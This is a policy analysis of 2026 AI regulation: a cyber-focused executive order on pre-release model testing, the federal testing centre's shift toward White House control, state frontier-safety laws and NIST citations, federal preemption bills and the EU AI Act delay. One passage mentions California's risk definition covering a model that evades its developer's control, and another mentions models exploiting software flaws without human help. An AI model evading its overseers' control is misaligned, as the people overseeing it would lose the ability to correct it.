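By spring 2026 the administration had a stronger reason to examine models before their release. In April Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted a new executive order. Such models could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help. According to the same analysis, the order was a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted anything it thought might slow AI.

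Trump was due to sign a stricter draft of the order on 21 May but called off the signing after David Sacks, an investor who had advised him on AI, reportedly raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described this version as friendlier to business.

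Section 3 of the signed text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, sets up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
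3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will count as one.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer stages its release as Anthropic did with Mythos, the government could therefore see the model more than a month before the public does.

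Section 3 is voluntary for developers, and Trump specified that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Other sections set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and require the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

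The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, lead the work on the framework. They had until 1 August to design it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The order does not name the testing centre and only requires these agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST. BGR reports that the May draft lacked even this requirement. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the centre nevertheless has a role in testing models before deployment. Since its mission is limited to unclassified evaluations, it probably complements the NSA's classified benchmark.

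| | Section 4.2 of the 2023 order | Section 3 of the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation on developers | Compulsory reports | None |
| Statute cited | Defense Production Act | None in particular |
| Models covered | Potential dual-use foundation models, at first by compute threshold | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary sets the technical conditions | The director of the NSA designates models |
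| Who tests | The developer | The government, if the developer gives access |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, self-replication, among others | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Other information | Training plans, security of weights, large clusters | None required |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, and licensing explicitly excluded |

The newer order could give the government better evidence about fewer things. The government learns more by testing a model itself than by reading a company's summary, particularly when the tests are secret and developers cannot train for them. But the order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. The centre can still test such a model if its developer has signed an agreement.

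The compute and capability thresholds also have different weaknesses. A company can work out for itself whether a training run will pass 10^26 operations, but that number is only a rough guide to danger, and an efficient developer may build a dangerous model with less. A capability test measures danger more directly, but its threshold is classified, so a developer can find out where its model stands only by asking the government, and no rule requires it to ask.

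### Who the centre answers to

Trump's order gave the centre no formal place in the new system, and its position inside the government was also changing. In April 2026 it hired a director, but the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Around the time of the firing, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre.

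Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce were the reason for bringing the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

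Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. This would be a form of capture in which a regulator dominates its own intermediary. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, an argument that has some force because the centre's budget is flat. The centre was never legally independent of the president, since the Commerce Secretary answers to him. But findings that go first to scientists at NIST are harder to change quietly than findings that go straight to White House staff.

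The critics would have less to worry about if the centre published its results. It suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to ABC News, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is a little too broad. It seems to have stopped publishing only its results for named models. It released its practices for handling incidents during training in October, and NIST is taking comments on its draft about measuring uplift until 22 February 2027. The latest model assessment on the centre's page is of GLM-5.2 and still carries the name CAISI.

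Outsiders can use guidance to run their own tests, but only published results would show them what the government knows about a particular model. The government may have good reasons to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model attacks software could help attackers, but that would not explain withholding even a short summary.

In August 2026 the Commerce Department also removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to an October letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026). The letter is mainly about economic and census data. It lists NIST among the bodies at risk but does not mention the centre.

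The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership. It did not say whether the centre can publish a finding the White House dislikes. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed or suppressed such a finding, and the account of the informal reporting comes from two anonymous former government employees.

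### Bills to put the centre into law

Commerce could rename the centre twice because Congress has never established it by statute. Congress funds it each year, but a Secretary who wanted to close it would not need Congress to repeal a law first.

Members of both parties tried to change this in 2024. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have authorised AISI, and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have created a similar centre under another name. Both bills got through committee, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. More than 45 organisations had backed authorisation, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, in a campaign that Robusto says ARI led with a technology trade association.

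No later bill to codify the centre appears to have passed. The law firm Pillsbury reported that in June 2026 members of both parties released a discussion draft of a federal framework for AI that would temporarily override some state laws. A discussion draft is circulated for comment before any bill is introduced.

Companies defended the centre, as policy feedback theory would predict, and OpenAI asked policymakers again in 2026 to give it more money and support. But the centre also adopted the new administration's priorities by assessing Chinese models and opposing foreign regulation, as intermediary theory would predict. Lutnick kept the centre and changed its work in the same announcement, so the evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations. The lobbying has been too weak to win the centre either a statute or a larger budget.

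A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the centre's independence would depend on what the statute said. Congress could require the centre to publish its results, or could give its director a fixed term. If the statute only named the centre and described its purpose, officials could still have it report to the White House.

### Old names in new documents

Trump's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies must not "acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which quotes the order.

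The legal effect so far is small. Trump defined the new term using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, so it covers the same systems. The change applies only to future documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). A company whose contract requires it to follow the "AI Risk Management Framework" must still follow the same document.

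The practical difficulties are greater. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Federal agencies use both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", sometimes on the same page. Someone searching a federal website may therefore need to try both terms to find both the newest guidance and older guidance.

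Researchers and companies usually write "superintelligence" as one word and use it to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses people in almost every field. Under the federal definition, an ordinary spam filter probably counts as Super Intelligence, because it makes predictions for a purpose that people have set. If a company's safety policy promises special precautions for superintelligence, a customer who reads the word in the federal sense will think the promise covers nearly every product the company sells.

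References to the testing centre are harder to follow than references to the technology. A developer might have agreed in 2024 to give a customer "the results of any AISI evaluation". The American AISI is now called CAISI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute has become the AI Security Institute and kept the abbreviation AISI. NIST now writes "UK AISI" for the British body. Unless the contract spells out the name or mentions successor bodies, the customer could reasonably ask for British results, and the developer could reasonably reply that it had promised only American ones.

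A reference that gives a document's full title, number and date will still identify the right text after another renaming. If it also cites the statutory definition of AI, its scope will stay the same until that definition changes.

The legal definition of AI may change soon. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the definition of AI. Wiley expects any related changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress amended the definition, every document that borrows it could change in scope, including those that don't use the new name. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said he can "guarantee" that the next Congress will not use "SI" as a general term for AI.

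## State and European laws that copied or cited federal text

State legislators borrowed from the 2023 order and from NIST's guidance both before and after Trump revoked the order. California and New York have put the order's compute threshold into statute. Texas wrote the Generative AI Profile into a law that its governor signed five months after the revocation. The president cannot revoke these laws, but Colorado has already repealed a law that relied on NIST's framework, and Congress is considering bills that would override several others.

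### Three ways to borrow a text

A legislature can copy another text, cite one version of it, or cite whatever version is current.

Copying federal text puts its words or numbers into the new law, so they still apply if a president revokes the original. But the new law also keeps the original's mistakes until the legislature corrects them.

A *fixed citation* names a particular version of a document, such as "AI RMF 1.0, January 2023". If NIST rewrites or withdraws the document, the law still refers to the old text, and the citation works as long as people can find that text. But the old text gradually goes out of date, and companies may end up following advice that NIST has abandoned.

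A *moving citation* refers to "the most recent version" of a document, so the law keeps up with the field without a new vote. But whoever controls the cited document also controls part of the law, and some state courts have held that a legislature may not hand over its power to an outside body in this way.

| Method | If the source is revoked or withdrawn | If the source is rewritten |
|---|---|---|
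| Copying | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed citation | Usually no effect, if the old text is still available | No effect |
| Moving citation | Unclear, though the last version may still count | The law's content changes too |

Legislators do not always make clear which kind of citation they mean. In Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019), the Supreme Court restated the usual rule for federal statutes: a reference to a specific section adopts that section as it stood when Congress passed the referring law, while a reference to a general body of law follows later changes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced models, defines AI by citing a section of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. If Congress passed the bill and later rewrote that section, the FRONTIER Act would probably keep the older definition unless Congress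 provided otherwise.

### The compute threshold in state law

The Commerce Secretary never replaced the 2023 order's interim threshold of 10^26 operations, and state legislators turned it into a lasting definition.

California's SB 1047, the first attempt at such a law, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable "critical harm", to be able to shut the model down, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, while the federal order was still in force.

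Newsom then convened a group of experts, which published its report in June 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes the next bill, SB 53, as a narrower, "light-touch" attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, eight months after the revocation, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the order's own wording. The legislature added that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and left out the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The law covers only models designed for general use, so a specialised model for designing proteins is probably outside it however much computing power it used.

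Companies with frontier models and annual revenue above $500 million have most of the duties. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also summarize for the state any assessments of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Companies with frontier models but less revenue need only publish basic facts about their models.

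SB 53 gives the public more information than section 4.2 of the order would have, because results under section 4.2 went to the Commerce Department. However, the state does not tell companies which tests to run, and companies may redact sensitive details. SB 53 also makes it harder for a company to change its own framework quietly, because the company must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

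The legislature limited these duties to catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. These three cases resemble the dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Tests for loss of control, which neither the Profile nor AIR-Bench covers, therefore have a legal basis again.

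New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. The version the State Senate first considered required 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, but it also covered smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it.

The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the definition with California's and dropped distillation. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's testing duties closely follow SB 53, though companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.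 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier requirement for outside audits is gone.

Illinois restored the audits in July 2026 with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as substantially modelled on the other two laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the significant further step as an annual audit by an independent third party, who checks whether the company has complied with the act.

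| Law | Main evaluation duty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Assess models for critical harm before release, with annual outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Assess models against the company's own thresholds and publish summaries | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same, described in more detail | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework and annual outside audits | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |

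Copying the threshold has therefore worked well. A developer that built a reporting process around 10^26 operations in 2024 can still use much of that process, but now reports to state officials and the public instead of the Commerce Department.

### The case against a fixed number

In his SB 1047 veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

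Better training methods make the problem worse. Suppose a model needs 1.6 × 10^26 operations to reach a dangerous skill level. If new methods halve the computing power required, the next developer can reach that level with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and not be covered by the law. Distillation can have a similar effect, so its removal from New York's act matters.

The best defence of the number is that it only decides who has to test. Under SB 53, companies measure danger against capability thresholds they set themselves. A rough filter is acceptable for deciding who tests if it catches the leading developers and spares small ones the paperwork. However, it does nothing about a dangerous model that falls below the number, because these laws don't require anyone to find out whether that model is dangerous.

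The threshold also needs updating. California's Department of Technology is to advise on the scope of SB 53 from 2027, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, but any change would require legislators to act. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the federal threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Cheaper computing may be a reason to raise the threshold, so that it does not cover ordinary models, but better algorithms can be a reason to lower it.

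The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

### Citing NIST in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies using high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), companies could demonstrate this care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI RMF. The act cited the "latest version" of the AI RMF, so the citation would apply to any updated version. It also accepted the international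 standard ISO/IEC 42001.

A company had a separate defence if it found and fixed a violation through feedback, red-teaming or internal review and was following a recognised framework. Compliance staff therefore had two legal reasons to map their tests to the AI RMF.

Neither provision came into use. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes and only moved the date to June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the act in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal court stayed enforcement in April, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026).

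Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to start. The legislature had passed it by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other, according to LawFuel. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. It requires notices and documentation, and gives people rights to correct data and appeal. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

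The replacement law imposes no duty of reasonable care and requires no annual impact assessment or risk management programme. It also drops the old defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes this loss as less significant than it appears. A company hardly needs a defence to a duty that no longer exists. But a company that built its testing programme to qualify for those defences in Colorado no longer has that reason to run it.

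Colorado repealed the law that cited NIST's framework, but the framework itself had not changed, so the repeal was not caused by the law's use of a citation that follows updates to the framework. A legislature's support for a test depends on its support for the law that requires it, and Colorado's governor had doubted this law from the start.

### The Profile in Texas law

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* cites the Generative AI Profile by its full title and refers to "the most recent version". A Republican legislature therefore gave legal weight to a document that NIST had written under Biden's order, even though Trump had already revoked that order. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026.

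The Profile has a limited role in it. A court may not hold a company liable if the company discovers its own violation through any of the following:

- feedback from someone who believes there has been a violation
- testing, including adversarial or red-team testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, provided that the company substantially complies with the Profile or another recognised framework

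Following the Profile is therefore not a defence unless the company also found the violation through an internal review. A company that found it by red-teaming does not need to follow any NIST document. This defence is easier to satisfy than Colorado's, which required a company both to discover the violation and to follow the framework.

Few companies may ever need the defence. Most of the Texas prohibitions depend on intent, such as the ban on developing a system in order to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Uneven results across groups do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate. A red team also seems unlikely to discover its own employer's intentions, except perhaps in a large company where one team does not know what another is doing. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected many companies to be reviewed under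 the act but few to be punished.

The review could still encourage testing. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask a company for the metrics it uses to evaluate its system's performance and for the system's known limitations, and a company with no test results would have little to send.

Citing the most recent version of the Profile also gives NIST some influence over Texas law. If NIST removed bias and misinformation from the Profile, a company could qualify for the defence by following the shorter version, without the Texas legislature voting on the change. If NIST withdrew the Profile and published no successor, the July 2024 edition would arguably still be the most recent version. A new title that used "Super Intelligence" could also cause disputes, because the act quotes the current title. Texas reduced these risks by accepting "another nationally or internationally recognized"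 framework. A company that also follows ISO/IEC 42001 would probably keep its defence whatever NIST does.

New York's new AI office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. State officials therefore have to examine the document before designating it. This takes more work than a citation that automatically follows changes to the federal text, but it is safer if the federal government later weakens its guidance.

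### Washington's attempts to override state laws

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law pre-empts, or displaces, state law when Congress legislates or when an agency uses a power Congress has given it. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore puts pressure on states. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

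In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court appears to have settled the question. The April stay paused Colorado's act without deciding whether it was constitutional, and the state replaced the act before any court ruled on the lawsuits.

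Federal pressure can change a state law without a court ruling. Colorado legislators rewrote their act while the Justice Department was challenging it, but the challenge was not the only reason. The governor had wanted changes for two years, and a state working group had already drafted the replacement in March.

Congress could override the states more securely. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped them from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The Office of the Texas Governor mentioned the proposal in the message accompanying Texas's act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed partly because nobody yet knew what federal law would require.

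Several narrower proposals followed in 2026:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| March | White House recommendations to Congress | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June | Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft | Bar state regulation of AI model development for three years |
| July | FRONTIER Act, by the same sponsors | Bar new duties on developers in three areas of frontier safety |
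| September | A Senate draft | Override state AI laws |
| November | Proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act | Override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones |

None of these bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which may improve the prospects of the November version.

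The FRONTIER Act is especially relevant to tests built around state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets. The Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting.

But the bill would replace them with similar duties. It reuses the threshold of 10^26 operations, along with SB 53's figures of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and undergo annual audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its benchmarks and methods, and it would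 lose the licence if technology made them obsolete. The Commerce Secretary could temporarily restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power Biden's order did not grant.

If Congress passed this bill, most tests for SB 53 would remain useful, and developers would mainly have to change the citation. Pre-emption without a replacement would leave many of the same tests with no law to refer to. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in return for pre-emption, the negotiators of the September draft want a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models.

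A developer that ties its evaluation framework to all three state laws could still rely on two of them if one state repealed its law. But if Congress pre-empted frontier safety laws, a single statute would displace all three.

### One national rule or several

Supporters of a national rule argue that developers sell the same model everywhere and should not need fifty compliance programmes. Smaller companies may not be able to afford the lawyers that large ones can. A national rule would also stop one state's legislature from effectively deciding for the others, which already happens to some extent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in those states and nationwide. Supporters also argue that federal officials, who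 have access to classified information, are better placed than a state office to judge weapons and cyber risks.

The same evidence weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier models. California and New York use the same threshold and nearly the same definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls their laws and Illinois's "substantially harmonized". A developer can often comply with all three by following the strictest version of each duty, such as New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audits. The complaint is stronger for automated decisions. Colorado's original act would have required companies to guard against discriminatory results, while Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination, so a test designed for one law would suit the other poorly.

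The main argument for the state laws is that there is no federal alternative. Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety, and the federal testing arrangements are voluntary. If the states had waited after the revocation, no American law would now require developers to publish frontier risk assessments. States can also try different approaches. Illinois will test whether annual audits work, and Congress could learn from the results.

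Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The November proposal for "floor preemption" is a compromise in which federal law would set a minimum and states could demand more. This addresses the fear that Congress will weaken existing protections, but it brings back some of the variation companies complain about. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are more protective. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is much harder to compare an Illinois auditor, who checks compliance, with a federal verifier, who judges whether a company's safeguards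 are adequate.

### The delay to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives a developer's tests a legal basis that Congress cannot pre-empt. Since August 2025 the act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. But European legislators can change the act, and in 2026 they agreed to simplify and delay parts of it.

The Commission had proposed this delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The main rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal they could start as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products as late as August 2028. It did not propose postponing the existing bans on certain practices or the evaluation duties for the most powerful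 general-purpose models.

If a legal requirement is delayed rather than revoked, a row in a mapping that links a robustness test to the AI Act's article on accuracy and robustness still refers to a real requirement, but the company has longer to meet it. Where legislators have simplified a duty, someone has to compare the row with the amended text. VirtueRed groups many of its tests by AI Act article, and a report organised this way also needs to show when each duty takes effect, or a customer may mistake a future duty for a current one.

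The delay also weakens the commercial reason for testing now. A bank that planned to test its credit-scoring system for the August 2026 deadline may reasonably wait for the standards, so it does not have to repeat the work. By December 2027 it may have replaced the system.
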